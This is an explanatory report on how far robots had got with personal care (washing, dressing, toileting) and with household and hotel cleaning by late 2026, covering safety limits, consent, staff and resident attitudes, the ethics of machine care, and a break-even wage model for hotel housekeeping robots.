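A carer washing someone in bed tests the water and supports each limb. She presses lightly over a bruise and more firmly on a dirty heel, and dries the folds of skin where sores start. If the person winces, she stops. A robot that gets this wrong may scald or scratch the skin, or leave it damp and dirty.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure what carers' hands do. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to wash six able-bodied adults with a wet wipe. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each, and cameras tracked their hands and the other person's body. In one recording, a clinician wipes up the back with one hand and steadies the shoulder with the other.

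The researchers then replayed some of these movements with a soft robotic hand on a mannequin. The hand often lost contact or pressed too hard because the mannequin's real shape differed slightly from the computer's model of it. So the researchers added touch sensors, which let the robot move towards the body until the pressure matched the clinician's and back off if the pressure went too high.

Ethics rules prevented the researchers from recording the washing of the chest and pelvis. Engineers who want a robot to learn intimate care from examples will therefore struggle to collect examples of the most intimate tasks.

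Robots have made useful progress on washing arms and legs, the easier part of a wash. In *SkinGrip*, Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2024) tested a soft gripper that senses how close it is to the skin. In 96 trials with 12 people, its average cleaning effectiveness was 88.8 percent on arms and 81.4 percent on legs, far better than a rigid tool.

### Dressing

Putting a sleeve on someone else's arm combines the difficulty of handling soft cloth, as with a bed sheet, with that of working around a moving body. A carer gathers up the sleeve, reaches through it for the person's hand and draws the cloth past the elbow. She can feel when it catches on a thumb. A robot that keeps pulling after the cloth catches can bend the thumb back or wrench a stiff shoulder, and its camera can't see the elbow once the cloth covers it.

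Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, added force sensing to their robot to make up for its limited view. They trained it in simulation on arms that stayed still, then refined it with data from 192 attempts to dress eight real people. The final test involved 12 people aged 21 to 39, who moved their arms during dressing as if scratching their heads or reaching into a pocket.

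Across 168 trials, the robot covered 85 percent of the arm on average. Two older methods, tested in another 96 trials, did worse in direct comparisons. But the robot began each trial with the garment already in its gripper and the person's arm within reach, and it took up to 80 seconds to put on one sleeve.

A year later, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, tested a robot that tracks the uncovered part of the arm and adjusts its path as the arm moves. Nine people tried it with a vest, a shirt and a windbreaker. The arm went into the sleeve in 89 percent of the 36 trials of the full system. The robot covered the whole arm when people waved or moved their arm up and down, but on average only half of it when they reached for an object. Participants also had to keep the arm still until it was inside the sleeve, which someone with a tremor may be unable to do.

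Both trials used healthy volunteers, who could follow instructions and pull away if something hurt. Even so, most of the people in their twenties who helped Hao and colleagues collect training data had tired arms by the end. A frail person might need the robot to hold up their arm as well as dress it.

### Using the toilet

Helping someone use the toilet involves lifting, undressing, cleaning and dressing them, often in a hurry and on a hard, wet floor. The carer judges how urgent it is, keeps the person balanced while she lowers their clothes, and decides whether she can safely step outside. When she cleans them afterwards, she checks for sore skin and may notice blood or signs of an infection. The person may soil themselves if a machine is slow, fall if it lets go too soon, or develop infections or sores if it cleans them poorly.

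There is little research on robots for toileting care. *RCareWorld* (2022) is a set of simulated care tasks designed with occupational therapists. In its "toileting" task, the robot has to lift the toilet lid. The research programme behind AIREC aims to have a robot change a nappy by 2030, according to 凤凰网.

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by redesigning the equipment. A toilet with a built-in washer and dryer already cleans people who can sit on it, with no need for a robot hand, but it can't get them to the toilet or pull up their trousers.

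### How hard may a robot press?

Roboticists usually stop the robot when its force exceeds a set limit. Hao and colleagues chose 18 newtons, roughly the weight of two bags of sugar. The stiff arm in the bath-scrubbing example would reach that limit if it misjudged the person's position by 1.8 millimetres, and a person can move that far by breathing in. With the softer pad, the margin would be 18 millimetres. Researchers working on the same task have not agreed on a limit, and Sun and colleagues set theirs at 120 newtons.

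No single force value could guarantee safety anyway, because injury also depends on the area that takes the force and on how fragile the skin is. A force of 18 newtons puts 100 times as much pressure on the skin through an edge of one square centimetre as through a palm of 100 square centimetres. A touch that leaves no mark on a student may tear a 90-year-old's skin.

Stopping can be dangerous too. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) studies robots that help with tasks such as feeding, and its robot makes an emergency stop when the force exceeds a limit. That works well for feeding, because the person can turn away from the spoon. But a robot that stops while holding someone above the floor still has to put them down. AIREC's controller halts the robot whenever it detects a risk of tipping over. A lifting robot therefore needs a safe way to finish or reverse every movement, including after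 a fault.

The main international safety standard is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, applies to mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers, including robots that touch people. It requires safe design, protective measures and information for users. Makers must eliminate hazards or reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

For a washing robot, safe design could mean rounded surfaces and motors too weak to crush a hand. Protective measures could include force limits and a stop button, and the instructions could warn against using the robot on broken skin. But somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable for a particular group of users.

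A second edition, ISO's *Robotics*, has reached the final-draft stage and covers service robots more generally. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), set no requirements for transporting people, and the British standards body BSI describes the new edition as excluding medical applications. The maker of a robot that lifts patients may therefore have to look elsewhere for detailed rules. It is also hard to show in advance that the robot is safe because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a typical neural network does not guarantee that a small change in the situation won't lead to an unsafe action.

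### A person who resists

To make AIREC's grip more robust, Miller and colleagues repeatedly pushed the simulated person's chest with forces of 300 to 500 newtons to mimic spasms and slips. The robot learned to wrap a hand over the shoulder and hold the body closer. That is sensible during a spasm, but it would be a terrible response to a woman who is pushing the robot away because she is frightened or has changed her mind, and a force sensor may not be able to distinguish the two.

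Carers have to keep checking that a person consents to personal care, partly from the person's face and muscles. Someone with dementia may agree to a wash and then clench her fists when the water touches her. Carers can then explain again, start with the hands, or come back in half an hour. An "accept" button pressed at the start can't replace these checks. Carers also protect the person's dignity by covering whatever they aren't washing and looking away when appropriate. A robot that relies on cameras has to keep the person in view, so a care home would have to decide who can see the images and whether to store them.

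Carers also talk to residents and observe them while they work. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which staff used bath time to get to know residents, encourage them to take part and look for damaged skin. Language software can now hold a conversation, and a camera might well spot a red patch, but a robot that only washes would leave the observation to somebody else, who would have to visit separately.

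### Can machines do it at all?

These trials show that machines can do parts of personal care. Robots can put on most of a sleeve and wash most of a leg, and they are getting better at coping with movement. Carers have long used hoists to lift people, and Miller and colleagues accept that specialised devices will work alongside humanoids.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that no robot has been shown to do a whole care task alone for the people who need it most. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) warns that a robot that scores well on general manipulation tests may not be able to maintain safe, sustained contact with a human body. Frail people are missing from most of the trials. In the bed-bathing study *RABBIT* (2024), 11 of the 12 participants had no mobility limitation and their average age was 24. *Effects of Robotic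 Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) notes that most research on physical contact with robots has involved general adult populations.

Care homes mostly use robots for tasks other than personal care. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that most current robots there do little or no physical manipulation.

### Do people want robot carers?

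The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at a care home in Japan, a country short of carers, to see what happened when the home brought in robots. *Relatives and Robots*, by Wright and Danely, describes three of them: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a robotic seal meant to provide company; and Pepper, a humanoid the home tried for recreation. Wright calls the attempts to introduce them a failure.

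Part of the trouble was that the robots created work for staff. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright as saying that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them during use and put them away. Many carers were also reluctant to use Hug, even though its makers hoped it would spare their backs. When carers lifted people by hand, they touched and joked with them a good deal, which reassured carers and residents, and the machine interfered with this.

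One home can't represent a whole country, and better robots might need less attention. Still, seven months of daily observation can reveal chores that a short laboratory trial would miss. *Robots vs migrants?* (Wright, 2019) also rejects the idea that Japan faces a simple choice between robots and migrant carers.

Other research gives some support to his point about workload. Trainum and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of what nursing staff want from robots. The review does not itself measure whether robots save work, but its introduction cites earlier research for the claim that robots have reduced workload in very few studies. It also draws on a previous review, Trainum (2023), in which 27 of 69 studies involved robots that needed staff to help operate them. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports more favourable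 findings from statistical research on Japanese nursing homes.

In Trainum and colleagues' review, staff most often wanted robots to help with physically demanding tasks, including lifting, bathing and toileting. This request appeared in 9 of the 15 studies. Staff were more divided about company and conversation, and in three studies they firmly opposed leaving these to a robot. They also worried about losing their jobs. Culture seems to matter too, since Finnish staff were more afraid than Japanese staff that robots would make care inhuman. More than half of the studies included fewer than ten staff members, so the findings are a better guide to why staff hold these views than to how common each view is.

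Evidence on how people who receive care feel about robots is just as mixed. An older Popular Science article, *Some Japanese Patients Shun Robot Helpers*, reports that old and sick people in Japan still preferred a human touch. But in two studies in Trainum and colleagues' review, residents felt more positive about robots than staff did. Henry Evans, who has been unable to speak or move his limbs since a stroke in 2002, has helped develop assistive robots. Miller and colleagues quote him as saying that for severely disabled people, "robots are the best hope for significant independence".

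Employers have their own reasons to be interested in robots. Charm Care, which runs private homes for older people in Japan, is investing ¥300 million in a maker of humanoid robots, according to the press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026).

Preferences also depend on the alternative. In the abstract, most people would probably choose a kind and unhurried carer over a machine, but someone who has been waiting forty minutes for help to reach the toilet may prefer the machine.

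### Should machines do it?

The main moral objection is that care is a relationship. The philosopher Nel Noddings, whose work 凤凰网 discusses, argues that a carer has to see the other person's particular situation and keep responding to it. On this view, a robot that lifts someone isn't caring for them, because it has no concern for them. A resident with few visitors may also have their longest conversation of the day during the morning wash. Social Europe's *robots in social care the human touch at risk* adds that staff lose something too, since personal relationships give meaning to hard and stressful work.

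The main argument for robots in personal care is that they could make people more independent. A person who can't get out of bed without a carer has to live by the carer's timetable. Miller and colleagues argue that a robot could give such people back some control, spare carers a physically hazardous task and leave carers more time to keep people company. Some people may also find it less embarrassing to be washed by a machine than by a stranger. Noddings's account doesn't rule this out, because a person can use a machine to lift someone and still care about them.

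Much of the disagreement is about what employers would do with the time that robots saved. If carers spent it with residents, the objection would be much weaker. 凤凰网 suggests that managers would instead find it hard to justify paying for human staff once machines did the tasks that can be counted. Residents could have a right to ask for a person instead of a robot, but that right would be of little use in a home that had already cut its night staff to one.

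## What could robots do in bedrooms and bathrooms by late 2026?

By late 2026 a humanoid robot could arrange the pillows and duvet on an unfamiliar bed in about two-thirds of attempts. Bathroom cleaning was less advanced. Robots were scrubbing toilets in some San Francisco flats, but people were steering them remotely. Nearly all the evidence comes from robot makers, so it matters how they defined success, how long the robot took and whether a person was controlling it.

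### How the robots learn

The household robots that have advanced most run on vision-language-action models. Anthropic uses the term for a pretrained program that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "make the bed", and outputs the robot's arm movements. Many times a second, the program reads the cameras and outputs the next small movement. If the duvet starts to slide, the next images show it, and the program can respond without an engineer having to write a rule for that case.

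Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a program that combines camera images, including some from the robot's palms, with data from touch sensors in its fingertips and readings of its posture. The program controls every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large and varied collection of recordings. In fine-tuning, engineers train it further on examples of one task, which they often collect by teleoperation, with a person controlling the robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard household challenges says that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times to make these recordings. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company,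 did both within months using only cameras, but its success rate across most of the challenges averaged about 52 percent.

Each hour of teleoperation requires an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time, so developers also want to use recordings of people. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people around the world to film themselves doing chores and other work. Figure counted 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and 30 minutes of new video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. The company filters the videos, checks for fraud, discards near-duplicates and adds written descriptions. A video of someone making a bed shows where the hands go but not how hard they pull. A robot's hands and arms also differ from a person's, so it still needs some examples recorded on the robot itself.

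Language models could also supervise these programs, which would help when robots fail to detect their own mistakes. Anthropic found that newer models are better at identifying when a proposed movement will fail. Adding a supervisor still made overall performance slightly worse, but the strongest models helped with tasks that the robot's program could not do alone.

### Epoch AI's ratings in February

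Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) graded 14 tasks on a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". It counted only robots that act without human control. Tidying a bedroom and folding laundry both reached the middle grade, "validated in lab", meaning robots had shown most of the necessary abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions. Cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish were one grade lower, at "significant limits in lab".

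The bedroom task was easier than a room attendant's job. The robot had to put loose items away and make a slept-in bed, but the bed could be slightly uneven and someone could tell it where things belonged. Sweeping and mopping did not count. None of the six household tasks involved a bathroom, although bathrooms took more than a third of the cleaning time in the Seville hotel.

The best evidence on bedrooms came from Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025). The company tested its robot in homes that were not in the training data, where it put clothes in laundry baskets, put other items away and made beds, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. The training data covered about 104 homes, and Rivière and Denain note that the robot did almost as well as one trained in the test homes. But it often failed on its first attempt, and videos of robots tidying bedrooms were often sped up, by up to ten times.

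For laundry, Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. A later model could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

Kitchen work is relevant because wiping a worktop is fairly similar to wiping a washbasin. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped surfaces with sponges and towels and cleaned a greasy pan, and Figure's robot loaded a dishwasher and started it, but no single robot did the whole job. No one had tested whether a robot that can wipe away fresh food can also remove food that has dried on. The same uncertainty applies to soap and limescale in hotel bathrooms.

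Robots had done even less with rubbish. Loki Robotics, which had run cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for six months, showed a one-armed robot carrying a bag out of a building by lift. But neither it nor Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, had lifted a bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September, Figure produced much better evidence on bedrooms. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without new training. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a model Figure had pretrained on Index.

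*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a write-up for South Korean programmers, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart. The last column of the table, calculated from those counts, gives the success rate per pillow, duvet corner, towel or toy that would produce the whole-task result if each item had the same independent chance of success.

| Task | What counted as success | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Implied rate per item |
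|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% |
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

Figure's own text gives 9 percent for the robot without pretraining, but its counts work out at 8.3 percent.

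Under the strict scoring, a robot failed if it put away only 14 of 15 toys, or if it folded a towel but left it outside the basket. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that a single safety intervention by a person also failed the whole trial. The robot had at most one minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

Figure's staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bedding before each trial. None of these items appeared in the training examples for the three tasks. Staff used an AI model to check for overlap, then checked by hand. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces were already in each home. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), which normally means the assessors did not know which version of the robot they were scoring.

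The two versions used the same design, the same examples of the three tasks and the same trial conditions, but one started from random settings and the other had already learned from Index. Pretraining on recordings of people therefore raised the success rate almost sevenfold, which is good evidence that human video can make up for part of the shortage of robot data.

Figure had, however, already fine-tuned the robot on examples of tidying, folding and bed-making from other places, with a separate version of the model for each task. The pretraining data also included these kinds of work, though 爱范儿 reports that none of the tasks made up more than 1.9 percent of it. The full collection is very large, and 1.9 percent of one day's uploads to Index would be about 800 hours of video.

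极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports in its headline that others in the field say the model does not generalise at all. That seems too harsh for what Figure measured, since the robot coped with new rooms, beds and bedding, while the version without pretraining mostly did not. The criticism is fairer if generalising means doing a new chore, because the test gives no evidence that the robot could clean a washbasin without first training on washbasins.

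With 140 trials, chance alone could also move the bed-making rate by about eight percentage points in either direction. The real margin is probably wider, because repeated trials in one home share the same bed and surrounding space.

For a hotel, the bigger limitation is that the linen was already on the bed and the robot only had to put it in order. An attendant also has to strip the bed and put on clean linen. If this added eight movements as difficult as the four in Figure's test, the same robot would finish about 30 percent of beds. Helix 2.5 did no bathroom cleaning, vacuuming or dusting in the test.

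Videos show a robot working carefully but not always quickly. In 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half, trying again from another angle when it failed to grasp the last item. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

In a more impressive earlier demonstration, Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids reset a bedroom in under two minutes. They hung up clothes, opened a pedal bin to throw something away, and made the bed from opposite sides so they could handle a duvet wider than either could reach across. They had no shared plan and exchanged no messages, so each had to infer from its cameras what the other was doing. Figure gives no success rate, and one good run cannot show how often the robots would fail.

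The 30-home test probably would not raise bedroom tidying above Epoch AI's "validated in lab" grade, even though it took place in real homes, because Figure had rented them and nobody needed the bed made. But the test greatly strengthens the evidence for that grade, because in February Rivière and Denain had found no sign that Figure's tidying skills carried over to new places.

Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that robots failed at roughly 88 percent of household tasks, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field. Comparing this with Figure's 56 percent success rate does not show that robots had improved nearly fivefold by September, because success rates depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, and Figure chose three that it had trained its robot to do.

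### Paid cleaning in San Francisco

Some companies already charge for robot cleaning. Barrientos reports in *Gatsby's Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call* that the first consumer home cleaning by a humanoid in the United States took place on 14 May 2026, when a customer in San Francisco booked one through an app called Gatsby.

Tau Robotics launched a cleaning service in the same city in July. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes the venture as a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier automation struggled. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the pilot was open to 1,000 households, and the robots vacuumed, cleaned kitchen counters and took out the rubbish. Euronews (2026) also lists toilet scrubbing.

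People do much of this work by operating the robots remotely. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says in Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. The arrangement was the same in December. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Tau usually sends two robots to each visit, each with its own operator.

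A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked the service without at first disclosing that they were a journalist. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment, and offered a second visit. That visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

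The robot makes beds and folds laundry by copying the movements of an operator wearing sensors. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said it could already vacuum and mop without human help. Her statement is consistent with Maxam's account if the operator watches while the robot cleans the floors and takes over for everything else. She also said Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November.

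A dripping tap is a small fault in a flat where the owner will soon come home, but in a hotel it could drip until the next guest checks in, unless somebody inspects the room.

An operator has made the Tau robot scrub a toilet by remote control, so its body can evidently do the job. That suggests the missing part is the software rather than the arms or motors, though its claw may still be too clumsy for some corners of a bathroom.

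Teleoperation does not save labour by itself. Suppose a robot takes k times as long as a cleaner and a person has to control it for a fraction a of that time. The operator's time for each hour of the cleaner's work is then

L = k × a

The robot saves labour only if L is less than 1. If it takes three times as long as a cleaner, it must need a person's attention for less than a third of that time. If it takes ten times as long, the limit is a tenth. A robot with a full-time operator, like Tau's, uses more labour than it replaces unless it works faster than a person. Driving Tau's robot to the customer takes additional labour.

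Tau also runs the service to collect data from each cleaning, which it uses to train models that need less human help. Remote work could also attract people who cannot or do not want to bend over baths all day. Neither advantage reduces the hours people work until the robots can do more on their own.

The Norwegian-American company 1X ran into the same limit with NEO, a humanoid for the home. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter in October 2025, when 1X was already presenting it as a product. For complicated jobs such as cleaning the bathroom or vacuuming, the owner had to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras. A hotel that used such a robot in stay-over rooms would have to tell guests that a stranger might be looking at their belongings.

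### Folding towels for a living

Robots have made the most progress with hotel-style linen that is handled outside the bedroom. DYNA Robotics makes a robot that folds laundry at a fixed workstation. In a trial described by Rivière and Denain, it folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, and 99.4 percent of the folds succeeded. DYNA then used the robot at Monster Laundry, where it folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent of the towels passed the clients' quality checks.

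DYNA's 99 percent success rate is much higher than Figure's 62 percent, but the tasks differ. DYNA's robot folds uniform items in one place, while Figure's had to find and fold four unfamiliar towels in a stranger's home, and one bad fold made the whole trial a failure. Counted per towel, Figure's success rate is roughly 89 percent.

Linen leaves the room to be washed anyway, so hotels can bring it to a machine, as a factory would. But attendants usually take towels from their trolleys already folded, so a folding robot saves time in the laundry without shortening their work in the room.

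### From homes to hotels

Training a robot with data from the place where it will work suits hotels better than homes. Figure trained Helix 02 this way, before Helix 2.5. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much task data. A family would not want engineers to spend days recording in its bedroom, but a hotel with 300 nearly identical rooms might accept this, because the same recordings would serve all of them. If Figure combined its broad pretraining with data from a particular hotel, the robot should do better there than it did in the 30 homes, though only a trial could show how much better.

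YYForce's plan to record housekeepers at a Novotel in Singapore follows this approach. The recordings could include tasks that Figure's test left out, such as tucking sheets, changing duvet covers and cleaning a shower screen. They would also show the order in which experienced staff work and what they do when a room is unusually dirty. Their value will depend on how well a robot can reproduce the work, particularly scrubbing, because video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing. YYForce's October announcement covers the collection of training data and gives no evidence yet that a robot can clean one of the hotel's rooms.

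Pudu, a Chinese maker of service robots, is planning a robot hotel in Shenzhen. Such a hotel could use many robots to carry luggage, deliver towels and clean corridor floors, but none to make beds. How much the hotel matters for housekeeping will depend on whether robots or people change the sheets and clean the bathrooms, and how often people have to redo the robots' work.

### Speed

In Rivière and Denain's examples, the speed gap between robots and people varies widely by task. DYNA's robot folded napkins at about 60 percent of human speed. Figure's robot took about 40 percent longer than a person to load a dishwasher. Robots from Figure and Physical Intelligence took about five times as long as people to fold towels. Jeans took at least ten times as long, and an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long.

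Slow robots can compensate by working longer. A machine that runs 20 hours a day can work at 40% of a person's speed and still do as much as that person does in an eight-hour shift. This works well in a laundry, where towels can be done overnight, but not in guest rooms, which have to be cleaned in the short gap between check-out and check-in.

Figure's time limits for straightening the bed added up to four minutes. A robot that used all of that time would take about as long as the Seville attendants took to make a bed with clean linen, which is much more work.

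The table shows the most advanced of these results for each step of cleaning a hotel room listed earlier. A demonstration is a test or performance by the developer, a pilot is limited use on real premises, and a product is something customers already use routinely.

| Step | Furthest result | Speed against a person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the bed | None of these tests included it | No figure | None |
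| Clear rubbish | Loki's robot carried a bag out of a building, but could not tie it | About 10 times slower | Pilot |
| Make the bed | Helix 2.5 straightened the existing bedding in 67% of trials | Up to 4 minutes, about as long as an attendant takes with clean linen | Demonstration |
| Scrub the toilet and bath | Tau's robots scrub toilets under remote control | Slower, with no measured figure | Pilot |
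| Wipe the bathroom | Physical Intelligence's robots wiped kitchen surfaces, not mirrors or shower screens | No figure | Demonstration |
| Wipe the furniture | The same kitchen wiping is the nearest equivalent | No figure | Demonstration |
| Restock | DYNA's robot folds towels in a laundry, but a person still has to put them in the room | About 60% of human speed on napkins | Product, for folding only |
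| Vacuum | Some hotels already use robot vacuums on open floor | No figure | Product |
| Inspect | None of these tests included it | No figure | None |

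## At what wage would a robot pay for itself?

No robot on sale in late 2026 can clean a whole guest room, so any estimate of the savings has to assume a better machine. The estimate can still show how much better the machine would have to be and how much the savings depend on wages. Mark (2026), in *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills*, reports that hospitality bosses who once saw robots as a gimmick are reconsidering them. One veteran executive gives surging labour costs in Europe and the United States as the main reason.

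### The cheapest way to do each task

Economic models of automation usually have a firm choose between people and machines for each task. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, considered inventions that reduce a firm's need for labour but increase its need for capital. Such an invention is profitable only where the labour it saves is expensive. Wages are high where productivity is high, so in Zeira's model only highly productive countries adopt it. Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, added a feedback in which high wages give firms a reason to install machines, which then raise wages.

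Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, write the output y of a single task as

y = ψ_L·ℓ + ψ_H·h + ψ_K·k

Here ℓ, h and k are the amounts of unskilled labour, skilled labour and capital working on the task, and each ψ is the output that one unit of them produces. Because the three terms are added together, any of them could do the whole task alone, and a firm will use whichever costs least per unit of output. If an hour of unskilled labour costs W and an hour of machine time costs R, the machine wins when

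R/ψ_K < W/ψ_L

Comparing hourly costs alone can therefore be misleading. A robot that costs $10 an hour is more expensive per room than an attendant who costs $22 an hour if she cleans three times as many rooms in the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo also split each ψ into a general part and a part specific to the task. Better batteries and chips make robots more productive at every task, but a robot can still cost more per room than an attendant if the part specific to housekeeping is particularly low.

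### The break-even wage

To apply the rule to guest rooms, let w be an attendant's hourly wage and b the extra cost of employing her, as a share of that wage. If she cleans q rooms an hour, each room costs the hotel (1 + b)w/q in labour.

A robot has a yearly cost K, which covers the purchase and upkeep, and it attempts N rooms a year at a rate of r rooms an hour. Supervision costs S for each hour it works. Each attempt therefore costs K/N + S/r. Only a share s of the rooms need no redoing, and an attendant cleans the others again from scratch, so the average attempt saves the hotel only s times the labour cost of a room. The robot breaks even when

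K/N + S/r = s(1 + b)w/q

Solving for the wage gives the break-even wage, above which the robot is cheaper:

w* = q(K/N + S/r) / ((1 + b)s)

The following example is illustrative, with round numbers that nobody has measured in a hotel. A robot costs $40,000 and lasts three years. At 8 percent interest, the hotel would repay that sum in three yearly instalments of

40,000 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻³) ≈ $15,500

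Including $6,000 a year for upkeep, K is about $21,500. An attendant cleans two rooms an hour and the robot cleans one. Employing the attendant costs 30 percent more than her wage, and 80 percent of the rooms the robot cleans don't need to be redone. One supervisor, who costs $32.50 an hour, watches five robots, so S is $6.50 an hour per robot.

If the robot works 5 hours a day for 350 days, it attempts 1,750 rooms a year. Each attempt costs $12.30 for the machine and $6.50 for supervision, which makes $18.80, and the break-even wage is

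w* = 2 × 18.80 / (1.3 × 0.8) ≈ $36

The table varies the robot's working day and the number of robots each supervisor watches.

| Hours a day | Robots per supervisor | Cost per attempt | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $18.80 | $36 |
| 5 | 20 | $13.92 | $27 |
| 10 | 5 | $12.65 | $24 |
| 10 | 20 | $7.77 | $15 |

The median American maid earned $17.07 an hour in May 2025. At that wage the robot would already pay for itself in the last row, but in the first row the wage would have to more than double. A 20 percent raise, to about $20.50, would not change the decision in any row. In this example, the hotel's choice depends much more on how long the robots work and how little help they need than on any likely rise in wages.

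The assumption that the robot takes twice as long as a person is optimistic, since Epoch AI found that robots typically take three to ten times as long. With the same 5-hour day, the break-even wage rises in proportion, to $54 if the robot takes three times as long and $181 if it takes ten times as long.

The assumption about failures could be wrong in either direction. If an attendant could fix a failed room in 10 minutes instead of redoing it in 30, the break-even wage would fall from $36 to $31. If someone had to spend three extra minutes checking every room the robot cleaned, the wage would rise to $41.

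For personal care, the calculation must also include the cost of injuries, because redoing the work does not repair them. Suppose one in 10,000 robot transfers from bed to chair ends in a broken hip that costs the care home $50,000. That adds an average of $5 to the cost of each transfer. Carers drop people too, so the comparison should count only the difference between the robot's accident rate and theirs.

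### When supervisors' pay rises too

The example holds the supervisor's pay fixed while the attendant's wage rises. That is unlikely in a labour shortage, since a hotel would be recruiting both from much the same pool of workers. Suppose it pays them the same wage, and let m be the hours of supervision for each hour a robot works. The break-even wage becomes

w* = (K/N) / ((1 + b)(s/q − m/r))

The second bracket is the net labour that each attempt saves. In the example, an attempt saves 0.4 hours of an attendant's time but takes 0.2 hours of a supervisor's, so supervision offsets half the saving. With a 5-hour day, the break-even wage is then $47 instead of $36.

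With two and a half robots per supervisor, the bracket falls to zero, meaning that the robots take up as much labour as they save. No wage is then high enough to make them pay for themselves, because a pay rise adds as much to the cost of supervision as to the saving. A robot with a full-time operator, like those cleaning flats in San Francisco, takes up much more labour than it saves. Its owner could still save money by hiring remote operators where wages are lower, but the saving would come from cheaper labour, not from using less of it.

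### Robot prices and subscriptions

The $40,000 in the example is within the range of current prices and matches the price Rivière and Denain give for the R1 Lite, a Galaxea AI robot that has shown limited bed-making. *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026) lists several humanoids with public prices in August 2026, including 1X's NEO and three from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Figure doesn't publish a retail price for its latest robot, Figure 03, but Rivière and Denain put it at $130,000, and Axios' *A glimpse at the humanoid future* (2026) reports that Figure charges roughly $1,000 a month per robot, including software updates and maintenance.

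The table shows the formula's results for these prices. Everything else is as in the example, with one supervisor for every five robots. The figures for purchases include an extra $6,000 a year for upkeep, and subscriptions are assumed to cover it.

| Robot | Price | Yearly cost | Break-even wage, 5 hours a day | Break-even wage, 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, subscription | $499 a month | $6,000 | $19 | $16 |
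| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | $11,200 | $25 | $19 |
| Figure 03, subscription | About $1,000 a month | $12,000 | $26 | $19 |
| NEO, purchase | $20,000 | $13,800 | $28 | $20 |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | $17,600 | $32 | $22 |
| Example robot | $40,000 | $21,500 | $36 | $24 |
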